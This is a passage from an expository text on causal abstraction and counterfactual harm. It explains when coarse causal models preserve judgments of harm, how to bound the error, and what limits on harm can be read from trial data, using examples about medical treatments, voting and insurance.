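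### Abstraction: letting the states fix the interventions

Beckers and Halpern repair this by deriving ω from τ. To find the coarse counterpart of a fine intervention, we list every fine state in which the chosen variables have their new values, and apply τ to each. If the resulting coarse states are exactly those in which certain coarse variables have certain values, the counterpart sets those variables to those values. Otherwise the intervention has no counterpart.

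For example, the fine states in which everyone in the third group votes yes give exactly the coarse states in which G₃ = 33, so the counterpart of making them all vote yes is setting G₃ to 33. The fine states in which voter 3 votes yes give all the coarse states in which G₁ is between 1 and 33. That range neither fixes G₁ nor leaves it entirely free, so making voter 3 vote yes has no counterpart. In the pill models, τ changes nothing, so the counterpart of giving the pill must be giving the pill. After that intervention, the models no longer match.

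A coarse model is a τ-abstraction of a fine one if it meets three conditions:

- Every coarse state is the image under τ of some fine state.
- Some function τ_U satisfies the compatibility equation with the derived ω, and every coarse context is the image of some fine context.
- The allowed coarse interventions are exactly the counterparts of the allowed fine ones.

Without the condition on states, the supposedly coarse model could contain more detail than the fine one. Beckers and Halpern take a model and add a switch that affects every other variable. The new model behaves like the old one when the switch is on, and can behave in any way when it is off. If τ always maps to states with the switch on, the bigger model is a uniform transformation of the smaller one.

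### Strong abstraction

Whether a coarse model is a τ-abstraction still depends on which fine interventions the modeller allows. A strong abstraction requires the modeller to allow every fine intervention that has a coarse counterpart, and every coarse intervention must be the counterpart of at least one of these. The modeller therefore can't make a coarse model qualify by leaving out interventions on which the two models disagree.

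Beckers and Halpern show the difference with an object that has velocity v, height h and mass m. The coarse model records only its kinetic energy, ½mv², and its potential energy, 9.81mh. Suppose we set only the mass. For any positive mass, some choice of velocity and height gives any pair of energies, so the coarse intervention derived from setting the mass is to do nothing. But if v and h are both 1, changing the mass from 1 to 2 doubles the energies from 0.5 and 9.81 to 1 and 19.62. Doing nothing in the coarse model has only one result in a given context, so it can't match both pairs of energies, and the compatibility equation fails.

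If we allow only interventions that set mass, velocity and height together, the energy model is a τ-abstraction, and Beckers and Halpern consider it a useful one. But it would be a poor model for judging harm if someone had injured a bystander by making a falling object heavier, because the energy model can represent that action only as doing nothing.

A coarse model can also fail to be faithful because some interventions on it make no sense. Beckers and Halpern imagine a grid of 100 by 100 pixels, each black or white. Their coarse model counts the black pixels in the upper half and in the left half. The two halves share a quarter of the grid, so if the upper half has 4,000 black pixels, the left half must have at least 1,500. We can set both counts to a possible pair of values, but we cannot set one and leave the other free. Replacing the two counts with a single count for the whole region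 gives a strong abstraction.

Actual-cause harm is especially sensitive to this problem because its definition lets us hold some variables at their actual values while we change others. If the variables overlap in meaning, some of the resulting combinations are impossible. Counterfactual harm requires less of the model when no causal routes are excluded, because we only need to change the action.

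### Constructive abstraction

Constructive abstraction is strong abstraction with the explicit requirement that each coarse variable have its own set of fine variables. The modeller sorts the fine variables into separate clusters, and τ computes each coarse variable from one cluster alone. One further cluster may contain variables that the coarse model drops. In the voting example, the cluster for G₁ is the first group's votes, and the cluster for T′ is the total. Dropping a step between a drug and survival is an even simpler case if the fine model is a conservative extension of the coarse one, meaning that adding the step changes no relation among the coarse model's variables.

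Beckers and Halpern suspected that constructive abstraction would be the most common kind in practice. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) describe it as widely used and adopt it throughout *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*. Beckers and Halpern also conjectured that every strong abstraction is constructive, given a few minor technical conditions.

Englberger and Dhami (2025), in *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, say they can describe counterexamples to the conjecture. In their examples, coarse variables cut across the fine ones. For instance, one coarse variable might be the sum of two fine variables and another their difference. But in this simple case, fixing one fine variable ties the sum to the difference, and fixing both determines the sum and the difference. An ordinary intervention, which only sets fine variables to values, therefore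 can't set the sum and leave the difference free, so the case is not a strong abstraction under Beckers and Halpern's definition. Lorenz and Tull prove that a class of such cross-cutting abstractions is strong, but their definition allows fine interventions that do more than set variables to values. Whether such examples refute the conjecture therefore depends on what counts as an intervention.

### Average effects and counterfactuals

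Two causal models can agree about the probabilities of outcomes and still disagree about harm. In one of the earlier models of patient S, the treatment does nothing, while in the other it saves half of patients and kills the other half. If we treat one model as fine and the other as coarse, let τ and ω leave everything unchanged, and allow every intervention on treatment and recovery, the recovery rates always match, so each model is an exact transformation of the other. Yet the models disagree about whether the treatment killed S, so an exact transformation can reverse a verdict of counterfactual harm. Rubenstein and colleagues acknowledge that they did not discuss counterfactual reasoning and leave it for later work.

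No uniform transformation takes the model where the treatment does nothing to the other model, because it would have to match every probability distribution over the first model's contexts. If all the probability is on patients who die either way, no distribution over the other model's contexts can match, since every patient there lives under exactly one of the two options.

Lorenz and Tull define counterfactual abstraction to capture agreement at this level. Both models must have deterministic equations and a probability distribution over background variables, and each coarse variable must have its own cluster of fine variables. A counterfactual query asks how likely a combination of results is when we apply several interventions to the same context. For patients like S, one such query is:

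Pr(Y = 0 if T ← 1, and Y = 1 if T ← 0)

A coarse model is a counterfactual abstraction of a finer one if, for every counterfactual query, coarsening the fine model's answer gives the coarse model's answer. The two models of patient S give 0 and ½ as the probability that the patient would die with the treatment and live without it, so neither is a counterfactual abstraction of the other.

The compatibility equation guarantees counterfactual abstraction if the abstraction is constructive and each coarse context has the total probability of the fine contexts that τ_U sends to it. For any fine context u and any two interventions, the equation gives the coarse result of each intervention in the same coarse context, τ_U(u). The pair of results matches in every context, so its probability matches too. The same reasoning works for any number of interventions.

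The converse also holds for contexts with positive probability, as long as there are finitely many interventions. We can put all the interventions into one query, whose answer gives the probability of each complete pattern of results. If the two models give matching answers, then for every fine context with positive probability, some coarse context produces the coarse version of its whole pattern of results. Méloux and colleagues call the condition in the compatibility equation "pointwise counterfactual consistency".

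Calling an abstraction "constructive" does not by itself guarantee this. Beckers and Halpern define constructive abstraction for deterministic models, where the compatibility equation applies to each context. Lorenz and Tull extend it to models whose mechanisms are themselves probabilistic, such as "half of treated patients recover". For these models, the test compares only the distributions after an intervention, which are the same in both models of patient S.

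A coarse model can also be faithful for some questions and not others. In *Neural Causal Abstractions*, Xia and Bareinboim (2024) define consistency separately for observations, interventions and counterfactuals, and even for a single query. They do this because researchers rarely know the true fine model and must fit a coarse one to limited data.

### When merged states behave differently

All these definitions have a problem if τ merges fine states that have different effects. Total cholesterol is the standard example. Xia and Bareinboim's abstract invariance condition rules out such merging. It requires that if two fine states have the same coarse version, the mechanisms that follow give the same coarse results from both in every context.

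Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, ask what to do when the condition fails. In their example, insurance plans 1 and 2 are cheap and plan 3 is expensive. A claim has a 90% chance of approval under plans 1 and 3, but 10% under plan 2. If an analyst merges plans 1 and 2 into a single value, "cheap", the effect of buying a cheap plan is ambiguous, because the chance of approval could be 90% or 10%.

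Their solution treats the coarse intervention as a random choice among the fine ones, made in the proportions that normally occur. Of the cheap plans that the first company sells, 80% are plan 1 and 20% are plan 2, so the chance of approval is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The second company sells them in the opposite proportions, which gives 0.26. To build the coarse model, Xia and Bareinboim split the plan variable in two. The part that records whether the plan is cheap or expensive stays in the model, and the part that identifies which cheap plan it is becomes a background variable. They call the result a projected abstraction.

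The coarse model then needs an arrow from the company to approval, although in the fine model the company affects approval only through the plan. Englberger and Dhami help explain why. They consider a chain in which A affects B and B affects C, and ask when we can merge values of B without disturbing the chain's structure. In general, either the merged values must have the same effect on C, or the proportions in which they occur must not depend on A. The cheap plans meet neither condition, because they have different effects on approval and their proportions depend on the company.

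Xia and Bareinboim prove that their method's coarse model agrees with the fine one on every counterfactual query, but only if we read the coarse interventions as these random choices. The answers are therefore averages over the merged plans. For customers of the first company, an expensive plan raises the chance of approval by 0.16 compared with a cheap one. No customer has a difference of 0.16 on any actual plan, because the expensive plan is no better than plan 1 on average and raises the chance by 0.8 over plan 2.

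Merging plans with equal approval rates would also be unsafe. Plans 1 and 3 both approve 90% of claims, but in the fine model their approvals depend on separate background variables. If these variables are independent, plan 3 would approve a claim that plan 1 would reject in 9% of contexts. The merged model would give the correct approval rates, but it could not represent the harm to a customer who bought plan 1 and had a claim rejected that plan 3 would have paid.

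The choice of proportions is also open to dispute, and Xia and Bareinboim acknowledge that there are many ways to make it. In *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, Beckers (2025) points out that "buy a cheap plan" is in effect an instruction to do one thing or another, and that we need a theory of what such instructions mean. Beckers cites Judea Pearl, who developed much of the theory of causal models and concluded that any method giving precise probabilities here must rely on ad hoc, metaphysical assumptions.

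Beckers also questions whether we can always move the lost detail into a background variable. In one example, X is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 100, and two other variables, Y and A, both equal X. The coarse model replaces X with a variable that records only whether X is at most 40. If it is, Y could be any of 40 numbers, so the coarse model is no longer deterministic. Yet Y and A always match, which the coarse variable cannot explain. Adding a hidden variable for the missing detail could make the model deterministic again, but Beckers argues that this variable may not stand for anything real.

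The argument is that the hidden variable must still take different values even where there is no detail left to record. In the insurance example, likewise, the background variable records which cheap plan a customer has, but it still has a value when the customer has bought the expensive one. Xia and Bareinboim note that their general definition does not specify how approval should depend on the variable in that case. The variable may be harmless as bookkeeping, but Beckers would not accept it as a fact about the customer if the fine model already contained every real distinction.

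*Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) relaxes the test to allow small mismatches, requiring only that the two routes end close together. But even an approximate test needs a map τ, and Beckers doubts that one always exists. Civil wars and inflation can both be causes, for example, but nobody has decided exactly which detailed states of the world count as either. If a claim of harm uses such a concept, we can't check the coarse model against a finer one until someone decides how to translate between them.

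## When counterfactual harm is the same at both levels

Suppose there is a map between a fine model and a coarse one, and the coarse model is faithful to the fine one. If the coarse model also has the right utilities and probabilities, counterfactual harm is the same in both. The proof shows what a modeller has to check.

### The result and its proof

Let a be the action and ā the default action. The result needs four conditions:

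1. Both actions have coarse counterparts, ω(a) and ω(ā).
2. The compatibility equation, τ(M_L(u, i)) = M_H(τ_U(u), ω(i)), holds in every fine context u when i is the action, the default action or doing nothing.
3. Utility depends only on the coarse outcome, so two fine states with the same coarse version are equally good for the person.
4. Each coarse context has the total probability of the fine contexts that τ_U sends to it.

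In the doctor example, the doctor withholds a drug from infected patients, 40% of whom lack resistance. The coarse model represents resistance only by R, which is 1 if the patient's immune system can clear the infection unaided. A finer model could replace R with an antibody level from 0 to 9, with all ten levels equally likely. A patient needs a level of at least 4 to survive without the drug, so the map τ_U sends levels 0 to 3 to R = 0 and the rest to R = 1.

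In the fine model, a patient whose antibody level is 2 dies without the drug and lives with it. The same is true of a patient with R = 0 in the coarse model. Conditions 1 and 2 guarantee such a match in every context. They also guarantee that a single coarse context produces both outcomes, so we are comparing what happens to one coarse patient with and without the drug.

By condition 3, matching outcomes have equal utilities. The harm in a context is the utility under ā minus the utility under a, or zero if that is negative. It is therefore the same in the fine context u as in the coarse context τ_U(u). If we write h for this harm, we can find its average by grouping the fine contexts according to the coarse context v that they map to:

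Σ_u Pr(u) × h(u) = Σ_v [Σ_{u: τ_U(u) = v} Pr(u)] × h(v) = Σ_v Pr(v) × h(v)

The first step works because h has the same value throughout each group, and the second step follows from condition 4. In the example, four antibody levels each have probability 0.1 and harm 1, so together they contribute 0.4 to the average. The coarse context R = 0 has probability 0.4 and harm 1, so it also contributes 0.4. The same proof with the two utilities swapped gives the result for benefit. As in the harm-benefit theorem, this average is the expected harm only if no hidden factor influences both the choice of action and the outcome.

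The formula that Richens and colleagues use after the event also conditions on what happened. Suppose we learn that an untreated patient died. Because the equation holds for doing nothing, a fine context fits this evidence exactly when τ_U sends it to a coarse context that does. We can therefore discard the other contexts, rescale the remaining probabilities and repeat the argument, which gives a harm of 1 in both models.

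If the asker excludes some causal routes, the proof also requires a coarse counterpart for the intervention that excludes them. For example, to find the direct harm of Alice's theft from Bob, we set the theft to zero while keeping Eve's gift at its actual value. A coarse model that contains only the theft and Bob's final wealth has no variable for the gift, so it can give the total harm but not the direct harm.

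We could assume less if we only needed expected harm to be the same at both levels. Expected harm depends only on the probability of each pair of outcomes, one under the action and one under the default. Lorenz and Tull's counterfactual abstraction requires the two models to agree on all such probabilities, so it can replace conditions 2 and 4. The models can disagree about other interventions, as long as they agree on these probabilities for the action and the default.

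### Dropping one condition at a time

Méloux and colleagues built a test case in which the compatibility equation fails. In their fine model, x determines both m and y, with m = 2x + 1 and y = 3x + 2, so m has no effect on y. Their faulty coarse model puts m between x and y, with y = 1.5m + 0.5. When x = 1, both models give m = 3 and y = 5.

Suppose y is someone's well-being, and an action lowers m to 1 when the default is to leave m alone. In the coarse model, y falls from 5 to 2, so the harm is 3. In the fine model, y stays at 5, so the harm is 0. But if the action lowers x to 0 instead, y falls to 2 in both models, and the harm is 3 in both. A model can therefore be reliable about the harm of one action and wrong about the harm of another, even when it gives the same y for both.

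If an action has no counterpart in the coarse model, that model can't be used to judge whether the action caused harm. In the model of 99 voters, suppose that the three groups would cast 20, 18 and 11 yes votes, one short of a majority. Someone bribes voter 3 to switch from no to yes, and the proposition passes. If the proposition makes the residents of one street worse off, the bribe harmed them according to the fine model.

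As before, no intervention on the group totals corresponds to changing one vote. Setting the first group's total to 21 gives the right result here, but in a context where that group would have cast 5 yes votes, the bribe would raise the total to 6, and setting it to 21 would be wrong. An intervention sets a variable to a fixed value, so it cannot set the total to "one more than it would have been".

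The opposite case, in which several fine actions share one coarse counterpart, is not a problem. The compatibility equation must hold for each of them, so they all have the same coarse result in any context. Xia and Bareinboim use this to prove that every constructive abstraction satisfies their abstract invariance condition. If the other conditions also hold, the harm is the same whichever version of the action the person chose.

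Condition 3 fails if the coarse outcome leaves out something that matters to the person. Suppose untreated patients with antibody levels of 4, 5 or 6 survive with lasting damage, which lowers their utility from 1 to 0.6, and the drug would have prevented the damage. The coarse model still correctly predicts who lives and who dies, but it gives every survivor a utility of 1, so its expected harm is still 0.4. In the fine model, 30% of patients suffer a further harm of 0.4 each, which raises the expected harm to 0.52.

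The last condition, which concerns probabilities, is easy to violate without noticing. Suppose the fine and coarse models have the same equations and the same four types of patient: those who live either way, those who die either way, those whom the treatment saves and those whom it kills. The compatibility equation then holds trivially. In the fine model, half of patients live either way and half die either way, so the treatment does no harm. In the coarse model, the treatment saves half of patients and kills the other half, so the expected harm is 0.5.

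Beckers and Halpern prove that when a uniform transformation exists, a modeller can always get suitable coarse probabilities by passing the fine ones through τ_U. But other coarse probabilities may match the results of every intervention just as well and still give the wrong answer about harm, in which case, as with patient S, no trial could reveal the mistake.

### Finer evidence about one patient

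The result compares the two models on the same evidence. A finer model often lets us use evidence that the coarse one cannot express, and that evidence can change the harm we calculate for an individual.

Richens and colleagues' second treatment cures 80% of patients, kills 20%, and has an expected harm of 0.1. Half of patients would recover untreated, so the harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 if whether the treatment would kill a patient is independent of whether that patient would recover without it. Suppose a finer model includes a gene that makes the treatment fatal and an immune marker that shows who would recover untreated. The table gives the expected harm as the evidence improves.

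| What we know about a treated patient | Share of patients | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 100% | 0.1 |
| The patient survived | 80% | 0 |
| The patient died | 20% | 0.5 |
| The patient died, and the marker shows recovery was possible | 10% | 1 |
| The patient died, and the marker shows it was not | 10% | 0 |

If we know only whether each patient survived, the average harm is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. If we also know the marker, it is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1. The average must stay the same, because averaging within groups and then across groups gives the overall average. So the refinement doesn't change a hospital's estimate of how much harm the treatment does on average, but it changes almost everything the hospital could have told a particular family. A family given only the coarse figure would have heard 0.1 or 0.5, when the true answer for every patient is 0 or 1.

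The last step assumes that the fine model is deterministic. Beckers quotes Jin Tian and Judea Pearl, who hold that chance in the data reflects our ignorance of details such as a patient's physiology and history. If we knew those details, every individual harm in this example would be 0 or 1. Beckers accepts this view only where such details exist.

For other cases, Beckers proposes a way to evaluate counterfactuals in models that still involve chance. The model must be causally complete, meaning that it omits nothing that could still influence the outcome. Beckers then treats the outcomes under different options as independent of each other. Suppose that survival after the second treatment is a matter of chance, with no gene or marker that determines it. The harm to a patient who died is then 0.5, the chance of recovery without treatment, and no further test could change it to 0 or 1.

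### Averaging utility over merged states

A modeller who merges fine-grained states with different utilities may give the merged state the average of those utilities. This violates condition 3, but the resulting error is always in the same direction.

Suppose two types of patient are equally common. Without a drug, both have a utility of 0.5. With it, the first type has a utility of 0.9 and the second 0.3. The coarse model does not distinguish the types, so it gives the drug the average utility of 0.6.

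| | Utility by default | Utility with the drug | Harm | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First type | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Second type | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Fine model, averaged over types | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Coarse model | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.1 |

The drug is harmless in the coarse model, but in the fine model it harms half of those who take it. It raises average utility by 0.1 in both models, so the difference matters only to an agent that penalises harm.

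To see that the coarse model can never overstate expected harm in this way, let D be the default utility minus the utility under the action in a fine context. The harm in that context is max(0, D), which is never less than D and never less than 0. The average of max(0, D) over a merged group is therefore at least the average of D, and also at least 0. So:

average of max(0, D) ≥ max(0, average of D)

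The left side is the group's expected harm in the fine model, and the right side is its harm in the coarse model. Averaging both sides over the groups, weighted by their probabilities, gives the same inequality for the whole population.

The coarse model understates benefit by the same amount as it understates harm. By the harm-benefit theorem, benefit minus harm equals the gain in expected utility, and averaging does not change that gain. If harm is too low by 0.1, benefit must also be too low by 0.1.

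Let H and B be the expected harm and benefit within one merged group in the fine model. The coarse harm is max(0, H − B), which is lower than H by the smaller of H and B. In the example, H = 0.1 and B = 0.2, so the error is 0.1. If an action harms some members of a group and benefits none, or the reverse, the coarse figures are exact, however much the members differ in other ways. A modeller deciding where to add detail can therefore look for groups in which an action harms some members and benefits others.

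It also follows that splitting groups further cannot lower expected harm. An action found to have some expected harm will therefore still have some after any number of splits, but one found to have none may have some after the next split.

The inequality depends on giving each action its own average utility in each group, weighted by how common the merged cases are there. If a modeller instead treated the second type of patient as typical and used that type's utility for the drug, the coarse harm would be 0.2, which is too high. A single utility for "alive", averaged over treated and untreated patients, can make the coarse harm too high or too low.

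A modeller can leave out the patient types and still get the right answer by treating the drug's utility as random, equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.3. The expected harm is then 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Xia and Bareinboim's projected abstraction similarly turns lost detail into a background variable.

However, the same random value must apply under both options. Suppose that without the drug the first type had a utility of 0.8 and the second 0.2. The drug would then benefit everyone, so the expected harm would be zero. But if we drew a patient's type separately for each option, a quarter of the draws would compare 0.8 without the drug to 0.3 with it, and the expected harm would be 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125.

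Averaging would matter in a model that Richens and colleagues use for aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. The model comes from a meta-analysis of randomised trials and predicts how much a patient's symptoms will improve at each daily dose. Two coefficients that determine the drug's effect vary at random. If we replaced them with their averages, the dose with the best average effect would help every patient, so its harm compared with no drug would be zero. With the variation left in, the expected harm is positive and rises steeply near that dose. Richens and colleagues find that a lower dose can reduce the harm by 90% while reducing the treatment effect by only 2%, but someone using the averaged model would have no reason to consider it.

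### Measuring how unfaithful a model is

Few coarse models satisfy the compatibility equation exactly. In *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern give the example of El Niño. The fine model contains wind speeds and sea surface temperatures at many points across the equatorial Pacific, which Chalupka and colleagues had reduced to one coarse variable for wind and one for temperature. One value of the temperature variable matched what people commonly call El Niño. The coarse model's predictions were informative but imperfect.

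To measure the error for one intervention in one context, we follow both routes in the compatibility equation and measure the distance between the two coarse states that we reach. The user chooses how to measure distance, and can give a variable zero weight if it does not matter for the purpose. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern combine these distances in four ways:

- The worst-case error is the largest distance over all contexts and allowed interventions. It is zero exactly when the coarse model is a τ-abstraction.
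- The expected error averages the distance over contexts, and then takes the intervention with the largest average.
- The chance of a large error is the probability that the distance is at least some amount β, again for the worst intervention.
- The intervention-weighted error also averages over the different ways of carrying out a coarse intervention, according to how likely each one is.

The last measure deals with cases that are possible but absurd. For example, a room could average 70°F with one corner superheated and the rest freezing. A heater with a fan will almost never produce this, so it makes sense to give that case little weight.

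Errors can also grow when a modeller simplifies in stages. If we build an exact abstraction and then approximate it, the final error is no larger than the error of the approximation. If we approximate the fine model first and then abstract, the second step may multiply the error by a factor k, which measures how much τ can stretch distances. In the voting model, 49 and 50 yes votes differ by only one vote at the fine level, but τ maps them to a defeat and a victory.

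Later work has added other measures of error. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) combines errors across interventions and a chosen set of environments. *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026) defines a separate error for each layer of causal knowledge. The relevant error for counterfactual harm is the one at the counterfactual layer.

### Tests on simulated systems

Méloux and colleagues tested more than thirty measures of whether a coarse model is a valid description of a finer one. They used ten simulated systems, each with a known correct coarse model. One was a gas, with individual particles in the fine model and a gas law in the coarse one. Others included a population of predators and prey, and an early computer processor simulated down to its transistors. For each system, they also made faulty versions by altering one of the models or the map between them.

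The researchers converted the scores to a common scale and wanted a measure to give at most 0.10 to a correct pair of models and at least 0.15 to a faulty one. Many measures failed this test or did not apply to most of the systems. The measures based on causal abstraction separated correct from faulty pairs most reliably.

The researchers then built six small models with faults that were hard to detect. Some gave the same results as a correct model until someone intervened on a particular variable. Over 100 runs of each, only the researchers' own measure, the causal abstraction error, detected all six faults. It averages the distance between the two routes over randomly chosen interventions. It also disturbs the fine variables that the coarse model leaves out, to check that they have no effect. Without this check, the measure missed two of the six.

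One of those two faults is a hidden backup cause, which could easily reverse a judgment of harm. In the coarse model, x affects m and m affects y. In the fine model, y is also 1 whenever exactly one of two variables that the coarse model omits is 1. Suppose x is whether a patient gets a medicine, y is whether the patient survives, and a doctor stops the medicine. In the coarse model the patient dies, so stopping the medicine does a harm of 1. In the fine model, if the backup is active, the patient survives anyway and the harm is 0.

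About 30 interventions were enough to detect most faults, although the gas needed more. Rare faults also took more interventions to detect. In one experiment, a small neural network ranked the items in a list, and the faulty coarse model was wrong only when the first item was the smallest. This happened less often with longer lists, and a 95% chance of detecting the fault required roughly 2.5 times as many interventions as there were items in the list. At that rate, a fault that affects one patient in 1,000 would take about 2,500 interventions to find, and the verdict for that patient could be completely wrong.

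Méloux and colleagues also prove that the total error along a chain of models is at most the sum of the errors at each step, under certain assumptions about distances and about how researchers choose the interventions. If the step from a fine model to an intermediate one has an error of 0.02, and the step from the intermediate model to a coarse one has an error of 0.03, the total error is at most 0.05.

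These results are encouraging for anyone who wants to check a coarse model, but they do not directly test harm. All of the coarse models are deterministic, and Méloux and colleagues leave the full counterfactual case for future work. When a simulation itself involves chance, as the gas simulation does, they compare distributions of outcomes. The two models of patient S would score zero on such a comparison. Only two of the ten main systems have omitted variables to disturb, so most of the evidence for the check that disturbs them comes from the small constructed models.

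### How far off the harm can be

If we know how far a coarse model's outcomes can be from the truth, we can work out how far off the harm calculated from it can be. Suppose the distance between the two routes is at most ε for both the action and the default action, and utility changes by at most a constant L per unit of distance between outcomes. Suppose also that the other conditions for the exact result still hold.

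The utilities under the action and under the default are then each off by at most Lε, so their difference is off by at most 2Lε. Replacing negative differences with zero cannot increase the error, so the harm in each context is also off by at most 2Lε, and so is the average harm over contexts.

For example, suppose a symptom scale runs from 0 to 100, each point lowers utility by 0.01, and the coarse model can be wrong by 5 points. The utilities with and without the treatment can each be off by 0.05, so the harm can be off by 0.1. It is off by the full 0.1 only if the two errors are in opposite directions. If the coarse model overstates every patient's symptoms by 5 points in both cases, the errors cancel and the harm is exactly right.

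The worst-case error of Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern gives a value for ε that covers every individual. If we have only their expected error, the same calculation limits the error in expected harm, but the harm to one person could be much further off. We can also use the chance of a large error. Suppose that utility runs from 0 to 1 and that, for each action, the distance reaches β with probability at most q. The expected harm is then off by at most 2Lβ + 2q. The first term covers the contexts with small errors, and the second covers those where at least one action has a large error.

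None of these limits applies to harm we calculate after observing an outcome. A small error in the outcomes can change which contexts fit the observation, and the harm in those contexts may be very different.

We can be sure of a yes-or-no verdict from the coarse model only if the outcome differs from the default by more than 2Lε in that model. In the symptom example, 2Lε is 0.1. If a treated patient is 0.3 below the default in the coarse model, the true figure is between 0.2 and 0.4 below, so the treatment did harm the patient. If the patient is only 0.04 below, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.14 below the default to 0.06 above it, so the treatment may not have harmed the patient.

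Actual-cause harm has a similar problem with condition H1, which requires the person's utility to be below the default utility. If the person's utility in the coarse model is within Lε of the default, H1 may hold in one model and fail in the other.

If the outcomes are, for example, life and death, and the distance between them is 1, a coarse model's prediction for a patient is either exactly right or off by 1. The worst-case limit is then useless unless the model is never wrong. The share of wrong predictions is more informative. If the coarse model is wrong about survival for 3% of patients with the treatment and 3% without it, the expected harm is off by at most 0.06, and at most 6% of patients get the wrong verdict.

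## Harm hidden behind probabilities

A coarse model can predict every recovery rate correctly without determining how many patients a treatment harms. Richens and colleagues describe two treatments that both raise recovery from 50% to 80%, but one has an expected harm of 0 and the other 0.1. To find how much harm is compatible with these rates, we can sort patients by what would happen to them with and without treatment.

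| Type of patient | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 | Most harmful possibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovers either way | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| Recovers only if treated | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Recovers only if untreated | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| Dies either way | 20% | 10% | 0% |

As before, Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients, and Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the rest. The last column describes an imaginary treatment with the same recovery rates. If life has a utility of 1, death a utility of 0, and the default is no treatment, expected harm is the share of patients who recover only if untreated.

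Call this share k. Since 50% of patients recover without treatment, 0.5 − k must recover either way. Since 80% recover with it, 0.3 + k must recover only if treated, which leaves 0.2 − k who die either way. None of these shares can be negative, so k can be anything from 0 to 0.2. A larger trial would not narrow this range, because all the models in the range predict the same recovery rates and are exact transformations of one another.

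The same reasoning works for any treatment. If a share p of patients recover with it and a share q without it, then:

max(0, q − p) ≤ harm ≤ min(q, 1 − p)

If treatment lowers the recovery rate from q to p, the share of patients it harms must be at least q − p. That share can't exceed q or 1 − p, because every patient harmed would have recovered untreated and dies when treated.

In *What's the Harm?*, Kallus (2022) applies these limits to tests of website changes. If half of the users shown the old version click a link, and half of those shown the new version do too, the change may have affected nobody, or it may have led half of all users to click and stopped the other half from clicking.

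### A marker that exposes harm

Now suppose a blood marker divides the patients into two equal groups, and a trial reports the recovery rates for each.

| | Recovery untreated | Recovery treated | Least harm | Most harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker present | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Marker absent | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| All patients | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The overall recovery rates are the same as before, but the treatment lowers recovery among patients with the marker from 90% to 70%. It must therefore kill at least 20% of them, or 10% of all patients. The treatment might have been harmless in the coarse model, but it certainly harms some patients in the finer one. These results rule out Treatment 1 and are consistent with Treatment 2.

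Without the marker, the chance that a patient who died under treatment would otherwise have lived could be anywhere from 0 to 100%. Of all patients with the marker, 30% die when treated and at least 20% die because of the treatment, so if the patient had the marker, the chance is at least two in three.

A different marker could have made the treatment look much safer. Suppose one group's recovery rate rises with treatment from 0.9 to 1 and the other's from 0.1 to 0.6. The overall rates are again 0.5 and 0.8, but nobody in the first group can be harmed and at most 10% of the second group can. The harm is therefore between 0 and 0.05.

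Adding a marker can narrow the range but never widen it. The lower limit rises if the treatment reduces recovery in some groups and increases it in others. The upper limit falls if q is less than 1 − p in some groups and greater in others. So if the recovery rates are right, dividing the groups further can't overturn a finding that the treatment harms somebody, but it can overturn a finding that the treatment may be harmless.

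Kallus proves that averaging the limits over the groups gives the narrowest range the data can support for the share of people harmed. The data determine this share exactly only if, in practically every group, the outcome is certain under at least one of the two options. Dawid and Senn call this "a most unusual state of affairs". Kallus also develops a way to estimate the limits from real data and applies it to career counselling for unemployed people in France.

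The lower limit also shows how much doctors can gain by choosing whom to treat. If they treat only patients without the marker, 90% of each group recover, compared with 80% overall when everyone is treated. This gain of 0.1 equals the least possible harm because treating everyone lowers the recovery rate by q − p in each group where q is larger than p, and the lower limit is the average of these losses. Any harm that can be proved from the data is therefore harm that doctors can prevent by withholding treatment from a group they can identify.

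After that, the data can't prove any further harm. The better policy, treating only patients without the marker, harms between 0 and 10% of patients compared with the reverse policy. Kallus proves that this range always starts at 0 when each group gets its better option.

### What patients would have chosen

Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl propose narrowing the range by combining a randomised trial with records of patients who chose their own treatment. Dawid and Senn, who oppose the proposal, explain that it works because the treatment a patient would choose acts as a marker, even if nobody recorded it in the trial.

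In an example from Mueller and Pearl, 49% of treated patients and 21% of untreated patients in a trial recover, and the figures are the same for men and women. The trial alone shows only that the harm is between 0 and 0.21. Outside the trial, 70% of men choose the treatment. Men who choose it and recover make up 49% of all men, and men who refuse it and recover make up another 21%.

In the trial, 49% of men recover when treated regardless of their wishes. The men who would have chosen treatment account for all of these recoveries, so those who would have refused it never recover when treated. By the same reasoning, men who would have chosen treatment never recover without it. The table gives these results and those for women.

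| | Share | Recovery treated | Recovery untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men who would choose treatment | 70% | 70% | 0% |
| Men who would refuse it | 30% | 0% | 70% |
| Women who would choose treatment | 70% | 27% | 0% |
| Women who would refuse it | 30% | 100% | 70% |

The treatment harms 70% of the men who would refuse it, or 21% of all men, but it harms no women. Men and women had identical trial results, so the trial could not have revealed this difference.

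The calculation assumes that the patients in the trial and in the records are alike, which Dawid and Senn find highly implausible. They cite the TARGET study of osteoarthritis drugs, in which some centres compared lumiracoxib with naproxen and others compared it with ibuprofen. The two parts had nearly identical protocols, but their patients differed at the start, and the results for patients taking lumiracoxib also differed between the parts. If two parts of one study can differ this much, a trial and a set of medical records may differ more.

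### The dispute over counterfactual harm in medicine

Critics of counterfactual harm object to the decisions it leads to and the facts it presupposes. A doctor who counts harm three times as heavily as benefit would withhold the treatment from the men in the example, because the benefit is 0.49 and three times the harm is 0.63. Only 21% of the men would then recover instead of 49%, and Dawid and Senn find it difficult to see how this could be ethical.

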